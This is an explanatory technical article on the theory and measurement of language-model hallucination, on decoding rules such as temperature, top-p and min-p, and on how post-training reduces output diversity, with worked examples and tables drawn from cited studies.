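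The bound is weak when a question has few possible wrong answers. A birthday has only 364 possible wrong dates, which makes the third term about 0.82 at 99% confidence, so with 20% singletons the theorem guarantees nothing. The later theorem described below works much better for birthdays.

#### Could the bound be higher?

Kalai and Vempala show that the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be made much stronger in general. They imagine a program that memorises every fact in its sample. With probability MF, it states a random factoid it has not seen, and otherwise it states a random one it has seen. This program is very likely to be almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF. It would be a very poor language model, though, because it mentions Einstein's birthday no more often than a stranger's.

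They also accept that real text could break their assumptions in ways that reduce hallucination, for example by having several facts in each document.

### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by comparing two tasks: writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test of judgement, half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. They prove that

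err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test examples that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted texts and their true total probability.

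The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes its examples. Each error the model wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv but more than 1/|E| to err, because its probability is above the threshold. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. If δ is zero, the model gives rejected texts the right total probability. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of that total and errors make up the rest.

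Suppose, for example, that people write equally often about everyone's birthday, and that a model has learned the dates for 80% of people and guesses uniformly for the rest. It writes a wrong date 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of the time. In the test, it accepts the dates it has learned and rejects everything else, so it misjudges only the true birthdays of the other 20% of people, which make up 10% of the examples. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 = 19.7%, just below the actual error rate.

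A model that only recites the birthdays it has learned never makes an error. It accepts the same texts but gives them all of its probability, although their true share is 80%, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. Training pushes away from such a model because the other 20% of birthdays also occur in people's writing, and the logarithmic loss for them would be infinite.

Milder miscalibration also raises the loss, as it does with token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the loss changes when the probabilities of all accepted texts are scaled by the same factor, so δ should be close to zero in a flexible model that has reached a minimum.

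#### The singleton rate

The same paper extends the argument to questions and to the answer "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. For questions with random, unrelated answers, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

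where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and, with the same confidence, has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, if every question has the same number of wrong answers. The table applies both formulas to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any model | Maximum error rate for the algorithm |
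|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

If the answer to a question never appears in the training data, training produces the same model whatever the answer is. In the proof, we can therefore treat the answer as if it were chosen at random after training. No model can recognise such an answer better than chance, so its errors in the judgement test are about half the missing mass. Multiplying by the factor of 2 gives the full missing mass.

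Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The number of these singletons serves only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the data, so a model that had memorised every singleton would face the same bound.

The result also assumes that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems too pessimistic for some uses, since people who ask mostly about celebrities should get fewer wrong dates.

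Adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not solve the problem. It is a valid answer under the theorem, but a fitted model gives it only as often as it appears in the corpus after similar questions. People who write obituaries know the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date too, even when it doesn't know the right one.

#### Errors that follow a pattern

The inequality for judging also covers models that cannot represent a rule. For example, a trigram model cannot use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common and these are the only two endings, the model must choose the wrong one at least half the time.

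Better models can avoid errors of this type. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that is missing from the training data.

### Innovation

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, even if calibration leads to hallucination, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid it within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements missing from its training data, and they call the total probability it gives those statements its innovation rate.

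Suppose that M statements are missing from the training data and that at most K statements are true. If every missing statement is equally likely to be true, each one is true with a probability of at most K/M. An innovating model gives some probability to at least one of them, so it hallucinates at least occasionally with a probability of 1 − K/M or more. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

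hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γM)).

If K/M is one in 100,000 and we want 99% confidence, the expression in brackets is 0.999. A model that writes unseen statements 30% of the time would then write false ones at least 29.97% of the time.

This formula includes neither calibration nor the size of the corpus. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem did not assume equal expected frequencies for unseen facts, but it became weaker as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that more data would eventually end hallucination. The new bound rules this out for any model that keeps producing unseen statements at the same rate, as long as true statements remain rare among them.

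Being selective does not help the model either. Almost all of the unseen statements are false, and the model has no basis for choosing a true one. Any unseen statement it produces is therefore almost certainly false, whether it spreads its probability over many of them or concentrates it on one.

The new result includes the old situation as a special case. A calibrated model gives some probability to every true statement, so if any true statement is missing from the training data, the model innovates, meaning it can generate statements that were not in that data.

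The result relies on a weak assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this framework, a statement is true if the source of the corpus could produce it, so for a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. But a new paraphrase of a familiar fact or a new sum is far more likely to be true than a random unseen sentence. The result is therefore convincing for new claims about someone's birthday or lunch, but not for every new sentence a model writes.

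In some theoretical settings, new output need not be wrong. Das and Srivastava cite a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a program can learn from valid examples alone and eventually produce only valid new strings. But avoiding errors may limit variety. According to Kalai and colleagues, related work shows that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

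Das and Srivastava tested their idea on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained n-gram models that predicted each word from the previous one to six words, and measured the innovation rate, which is how often the output was not in the training data. They labelled about 900 outputs by hand by whether each could be a review, and also had four language models judge the outputs. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

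This is weak evidence about large models. Das and Srivastava partly acknowledge this, saying it is unclear whether the relationship holds for such models. The judges assessed whether a text could pass as a review, not whether its claims were true. An n-gram model that looks back further copies longer stretches of real reviews, so we would expect it to produce fewer new texts and fewer garbled ones.

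### Abstaining, checking and looking things up

The theorems apply to models that fit their corpus or make new arbitrary claims, so they do not show that a finished product has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about their paper, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

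Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention on four leading models of 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted, and if not, the model abstained. The researchers report scores with and without a one-point penalty per wrong answer, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

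| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude, which already abstained on about a third of the questions without it. It also removed some correct answers from each model, which lowers accuracy scores and may discourage developers from using such methods. Most of the remaining wrong answers were ones the model had given twice, because a check for agreement cannot catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

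A model that abstains in this way is necessarily miscalibrated to its corpus, because it outputs "I don't know" where the corpus would have given an answer. Miscalibration alone does not prevent false statements, however. Das and Srivastava argue that a miscalibrated model that still generates unseen claims about arbitrary facts will get nearly all of them wrong. They suggest feedback as another solution, since a model that learns which of its statements were false could keep producing new ones with fewer errors.

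Kalai and Vempala note that a lookup database could prevent invented references even if it were built entirely from the training data, because it would supply titles that the data contains but the network failed to store. It could not supply a birthday missing from that data. A web search might, but if it finds nothing, the model still has to guess or abstain.

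## How sampling turns the distribution into text

To write text, a program draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where each token's piece is as long as its probability. For the falling glass, "shattered" covers the line from 0 to 0.90, "bounced" from 0.90 to 0.99 and "floated" from 0.99 to 1. A random number of 0.42 gives "shattered", and 0.993 gives "floated".

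Pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's unadjusted probabilities, produces each text as often as the model's probability for that text implies. Most programs instead use a decoding rule to adjust the probabilities before each draw, mainly because a long text needs many draws and one bad draw can spoil the text that follows.

### How small risks add up

Call a token bad if no sensible writer would put it there, and let r be the chance of drawing one at each step. If the draws are independent, the chance that a text of n tokens contains at least one bad token is

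1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 3%, a 500-token text almost certainly contains at least one, since the chance of it containing none is about one in four million. If r is 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 39%. That chance stays below 1% only if r is below about one in 50,000.

Both rates are assumptions. The 3% is Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure for the tail, and measurements of how often models pick unlikely tokens don't show how many of those tokens are bad. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave to tokens at each position in 300 human-written texts. On average, the top token had 48% of the probability and the top five together had 74%. About a quarter of the probability was outside the top five, but if the model was roughly calibrated, the human writers also chose such tokens about a quarter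 of the time.

Treating bad tokens as independent is also a simplification. If 0.1% of tokens are bad but they come in runs of ten, a run starts at only one position in 10,000, and about 5% of 500-token texts contain a bad token, compared with 39% if bad tokens were independent.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how errors grow with length in tasks that have one right answer, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. The formula that treats errors as independent fitted the results badly. A better fit came from a formula in which small inaccuracies in how the network weighs its context build up until they cross a threshold. Under this formula, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and eventually falls as a power of the length, which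 is slower than exponential decay. It failed completely in one case, and the experiment covers mistakes in calculation, not bad draws in ordinary prose.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 500-token text would have 45 of them and a 36% chance of an error, compared with 99% if every token could go wrong. But if the share stayed at 9%, a 5,000-token text would have 450 key tokens and a 99% chance of an error. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings and that nobody has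 yet measured its quantities together. They also note that later tokens can correct earlier ones, which the simple formula ignores.

### How one token redirects a text

An unlikely token can be a good continuation in text from a source the user doesn't want. In the mixture example, drawing "floated" raises the weight of fantasy from 5% to 95%, while drawing either of the other words lowers it to 4.1%. The average over all draws is still 5%, so pure sampling from a perfectly fitted model does not produce too much fantasy overall. But someone who wants an accident report gets "floated" one time in a hundred, and the text then usually continues as a story.

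The same thing can happen within factual writing. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how, after a model samples a wrong key token, the tokens that follow are consistent with the mistake, so the text is fluent but false. If a model writing a biography samples the wrong year of birth, for example, the most likely age at the subject's first marriage will be wrong too.

Other unlikely tokens come from no source and have their probability only because of estimation error. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) shows what these can do to a 5-gram model that mixes its counts with a small, equal probability for every word. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, its new context was also missing from the corpus, so it could only pick more words at random. One sample changed from a description of a skin disorder into "exchanged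 Volvo compositionsbackground prostate". A neural network does not fail so completely, because it can extrapolate from similar contexts.

### Temperature and truncation

The oldest of the common decoding rules divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

q_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T).

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the three glass probabilities, giving 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.8182. "Floated" therefore falls from 1% to 0.0001/0.8182, or about 0.012%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the distribution ranks the tokens by probability, and it doesn't remove any of them.

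Truncation rules remove tokens completely. If A is the set of tokens they keep, the new probability of each token in A is

q′(v) = q(v) / Σ q(u), summed over u in A,

and every other token gets zero. The rules differ in how they choose A:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches p.
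- Min-p keeps every token for which q(v) ≥ b × q_max, where q_max is the probability of the top token and b is a fixed fraction.

| Rule | "Shattered" | "Bounced" | "Floated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.012% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 79.0% | 17.0% | 3.9% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| Min-p with b = 0.05 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
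| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.95 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Top-p 0.95, then temperature 2 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0 |

The order of the rules matters, as the last two rows show. Applying a temperature of 2 before top-p reduces the combined share of the first two words to about 93%, so top-p has to include "floated" to reach 95%. According to Aboulalaâ, temperature is usually applied first.

The three truncation rules give the same result here but not in general. Suppose 1,000 names are equally likely after "My name is". Top-k with k = 40 keeps 40, top-p with p = 0.95 keeps 950, and min-p keeps them all. If "Paris" has a 99% probability after "The capital of France is", top-k still keeps 39 other tokens, while top-p and min-p keep only "Paris".

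### Why not always take the likeliest token?

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it never draws from the tail, but it often repeats the same text over and over. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 continuations of web page openings with each decoding method, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted how many texts ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also calculated the perplexity of each method's text, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when the model gives the text high probability.

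| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Top-k with k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Beam search tries to find the most probable whole text by extending several candidates at once. Greedy decoding can miss that text. If it picks a first token with a probability of 0.6 but no continuation exceeds 0.3, the resulting pair has a probability of at most 0.18. A first token at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 would give 0.36. But Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable texts are often dull and repetitive, so a better search does not solve that problem. Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again.

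Human writing is much less predictable. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, a principle from Grice that also helps explain reporting bias. Less likely tokens also accumulate over the length of a text. Even if the top token had a 90% probability at every step, a random 100-token text would typically include about ten less likely tokens, and would consist entirely of top tokens only about once in 38,000 times.

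The most likely continuation can also be false. If 60% of the passages about a medical myth assert it, greedy decoding repeats it every time rather than 60% of the time. It can even choose a claim that most writers reject. If 40% of passages assert the myth in one wording and 60% deny it in three equally common wordings that start with different words, each denial has a probability of only 20%, so greedy decoding picks the myth. It also doesn't help with an unknown birthday, because the top-ranked date is almost as likely to be wrong as any other.

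### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p to avoid both the loops of greedy decoding and the incoherence of pure sampling. They blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tokens that together get too much probability. Top-k was already common, but they objected that no single k suits every context. In one example, pure sampling continued a report about stranded whales with the migration of the "umidauda", apparently an invented species of bird. The top-p version still drifted from whales to birds, but it was easier to follow.

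The perplexities in the table support this diagnosis. Text from pure sampling was much less predictable to GPT-2 than human text, perhaps because unlikely choices had led the model into unfamiliar contexts. Text from top-p was about as predictable as human text. On a score that combines human judgements with the model's probabilities, where 1 is best, top-p reached 0.97 and pure sampling 0.67.

Hewitt and colleagues gave truncation a more precise purpose. They treat a model's distribution as a mixture,

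q(v) = λ × p(v) + (1 − λ) × u(v),

where p is the true distribution, u is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution and λ is close to 1. The smoothing limits the loss in training but does harm in generation. Truncation should therefore keep the words that p allows and drop those that have probability only because of u. The formula is an idealisation, since shared parameters make the real error uneven.

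By this standard, top-p often removes too much. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other word, including the surnames of other Donalds. Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and one that depends on the entropy of the distribution. Their suggested fixed threshold of about 0.09% would keep "floated", which has a probability of 1%.

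In one test, people read an opening and two possible endings, each taken from a text of at least 900 tokens, and judged which ending was more likely to belong to the same document. They chose the eta-sampling ending 53% of the time and the top-p ending 40%, and rated the two equal the rest of the time. In another test, the prompts were openings of Wikipedia biographies with the last three tokens repeated five extra times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating itself in 47% of texts with top-p and 26% with eta-sampling. Top-p did better after a list of countries and their capitals, where it allowed only the correct next capital, while eta-sampling also allowed other words. A sampling rule that makes long documents more natural may therefore be worse for answering questions.

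Under Finlayson and colleagues' bound, a high enough threshold keeps only tokens that can occur in human text after the given context. Both "floated" and any popular misconception can occur there, so the bound does not guarantee that the threshold removes them.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p for writing at high temperatures, with b between 0.05 and 0.1. In their example, a sentence defining a rainbow stops just before the word "light", which has a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, that probability falls to 34.4%. Top-p still allows "water" and "moisture" at this temperature, but min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

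"Turning Up the Heat: Min-p Sampling for Creative and Coherent LLM Outputs" reported that min-p improved both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. On school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.5, the open model Mistral 7B solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved 35.2% and 36.1%, respectively. Min-p roughly halved the drop in accuracy at the higher temperature, but a user who wanted correct answers could have avoided the drop by lowering the temperature.

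In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the human ratings in that paper and found that it had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone. They made 12 comparisons between min-p and the two other methods, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of comparisons. Nguyen's team ran a second human study in response, in which min-p did better mainly in settings where every method scored poorly.

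Schaeffer and colleagues also tested four sampling methods on the mathematics problems, using 31 temperatures and models from several families. When they compared the methods using the same number of settings for each, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, it scored higher for two of 12 models. Min-p may therefore be useful to someone set on using a high temperature, but there is little evidence that it improves a model's best results.

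### Hyperfitting

Carlsson and colleagues found that further training can make greedy decoding work well. They trained models on the same 2,000 short passages of fiction 20 times, until the loss on them was close to zero. This would normally count as severe overfitting, so they called it "hyperfitting". Human judges then compared greedy continuations with the original human text. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model's version or found it equally good, for passages of 256 tokens.

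| Model | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Top-p, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 4.9% | 34.3% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 17.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 25.6% | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 34.4% | 52.4% | not tested |

The hyperfitted models rarely copied the training passages, and blocking such copies made little difference. But the models became far worse at predicting human text. The smaller Llama's perplexity rose from 13 to 103, and the average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%. In a football report, one model gave "Manchester" almost no probability, but once the word was in the context, it gave "United" 92.8%. A model can therefore write text that people like even when its probabilities match the corpus poorly.

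Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Temperature* that hyperfitting changes which tokens rank first, which lowering the temperature cannot do. They repeated the experiment with TinyLlama and compared the result with the original model at a temperature of 0.59, which made the two equally uncertain on average. In the hyperfitted model's texts, the number of different tokens was 68% of the total, compared with 40% for the cooled original. Some of this difference is expected, because cooling cannot break a greedy loop. Stronger evidence of reordering is that about 13% of the tokens the hyperfitted model chose had ranked below tenth in the original model. Some of the words that make a text more varied and readable therefore come from the part of the distribution that truncation often removes.

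Neither study measured whether the texts were true. Judges who prefer a livelier continuation may well be preferring one with more invented detail.

### What truncation removes

Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes "floated" whether its 1% probability comes from a fairy tale, an estimation error or an astronaut's accurate report. Hewitt and colleagues warn that such rules could stop models from mentioning rare names and topics.

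Sampling can remove even fairly common outcomes. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for one of its models. With these settings, the temperature raises the probability of "shattered" from 90% to 97.8%, so top-p removes every other word. The model would then write that every falling glass shatters, although one in ten in the corpus does not.

Many wrong answers can still be sampled. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps 347 of them, at most one of which is correct.

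The effects of truncation also accumulate over the length of a text. Suppose top-p removes an average of 1% of a calibrated model's probability at each step. Human writers would then choose a removed token about once in every hundred tokens. If those choices were independent, 99% of 500-token human texts would contain at least one removed token, so the model could reproduce almost none of these texts in full, though it could still write similar individual sentences.

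## How training after pretraining changes the distribution

Post-training changes the network itself, unlike a decoding rule, which only adjusts the network's probabilities at each draw. Post-training can therefore make "floated" less likely before any decoding rule applies. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network on example answers, and then train it with rewards, which are scores for answers.

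### From example answers to rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining but trains on example answers, so the best possible model matches the frequencies in those answers. If every dropped glass in those answers "shattered", the loss is lowest when "bounced" and "floated" have zero probability. But fine-tuning is short, and it lowers a token's probability more slowly as that probability shrinks, so both words keep some probability in practice.

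Reward-based training needs a number r(y) for each possible answer y to a prompt. Call the model before this training q and the model after it π. As Aboulalaâ sets out, the aim is to find the π with the highest value of

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖q).

The sum is the average reward. The other term penalizes the new model for moving away from q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse divergence because the new model comes first, so abandoning rare answers adds little to the penalty.

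The best π is the old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to add up to 1:

π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting the definition of π* into KL(π‖π*) shows that the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so π = π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose each word is a whole answer, and "shattered" earns a reward of 1, "bounced" earns 0 and "floated" earns −1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies their old probabilities by about 7.39, 1 and 0.135 before rescaling them.

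| β | "Shattered" | "Bounced" | "Floated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 3.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 99.93% | 0.07% | 1 in 2 million |

A weaker penalty lowers the probability of "floated" further, but no finite reward brings it to zero. At a β of 0.5, the formula also cuts "bounced" from 9% to 1.3% because "shattered" has a higher reward, even though a bounce is an ordinary outcome.

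Many developers derive rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is an answer's reward, so raters choose an answer with a reward one point higher 73% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the network directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can use software to check answers and assign rewards, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

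Real training only approximates the formula. Reinforcement learning usually scores answers that the model itself has sampled, so an answer with a probability of one in a million hardly ever gets a score. Its probability changes mostly as a side effect of changes to other answers. Some developers also leave out the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes such a case in the OLMo 3 models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but actual training stops well before that.

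### What post-training gains and loses

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, all from the same base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured diversity as the average distance between the vectors. The "Think" versions learned from 2.3 million answers with reasoning, written by two other models. The "Instruct" versions started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of sources. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from pretraining to training with rewards. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

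| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | none |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity while imitating two teachers. This is consistent with cross-entropy loss, which trains a model to match its examples even when they cover a narrow range. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct model inherited Think's reduced diversity and then regained some of what Think had lost.

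On school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right in one attempt and Think got 93%. Yet every version, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Post-training therefore mostly raised the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce, as expected from the reward formula.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. Asking each question 16 times and taking the most common answer added 24 percentage points to the base model's mathematics score but only 0.4 to Think's, because Think's answers were nearly all alike. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the same method made every model worse because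 the most common answer was often the misconception.

The conflict between quality and variety was clearest in stories. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. But a language model used as a judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

#### Flatter stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how training after pretraining changes the stories a model writes. The researchers took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website, and cut each one at four points. Four successive versions of OLMo 32B then wrote five continuations from each cut. The table covers the *New Yorker* stories. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the topic change between neighbouring sentences, divided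 by the average change. It is high when a story dwells on one thing and then jumps to another.

| Continuation by | Unevenness | Distance from human style | Variety of style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.105 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's writing was also much more dramatic than the human authors', and the final model's was much less dramatic. A classifier labelled about 20% of the human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. It labelled 29% of the human sentences as neutral, compared with 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's.

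Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are over-represented in web text. That can be only part of the explanation, because a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would continue half a *New Yorker* story with as much conflict as such stories usually have. The excess conflict must come from an imperfect fit, whose effect perhaps grew as the model continued its own text.

Post-training also made the model's style depend less on the source of the opening. The final model wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a literary magazine or a hobbyist's website. On the table's scale of distance from human style, the largest gap between the three human collections was 0.61, while the largest gap between the model's continuations of them was 0.01.

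The change from base model to fine-tuned model is hard to interpret because the base model received only the story, while the others also received an instruction in chat format. The later changes don't have this problem. Post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma also showed less conflict and surprise than their base versions. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers found the stories flatter.

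### A preference for the familiar

Raters' preferences may explain part of the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer typical text even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that the answer more probable under a base model tended to score higher for helpfulness.

They express this as a reward of r(y) = u(y) + α ln q(y), where u is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting it into the formula gives probabilities proportional to

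q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same for all and drops out. The bias then raises the old probabilities to a power above 1, as a temperature below 1 does. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the power is 2 and they end up at 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, the most likely joke ends up at 92%. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, but these values can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

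To get more varied answers, Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities. In one example, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the same joke about a coffee that got mugged, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different ones. The method increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. But the improvement may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers worked about as well or better. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 93% with that prompt and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

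#### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models also give similar answers. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the similarity of the answers' vectors, where 1 means identical. Answers by the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers by different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

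In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Of the same-request pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Its size is unclear because neither team collected human answers to the same requests.

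They also repeated the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and a glacier, though many of these came from five models that often offered several metaphors at once. Less typical ideas therefore kept some probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

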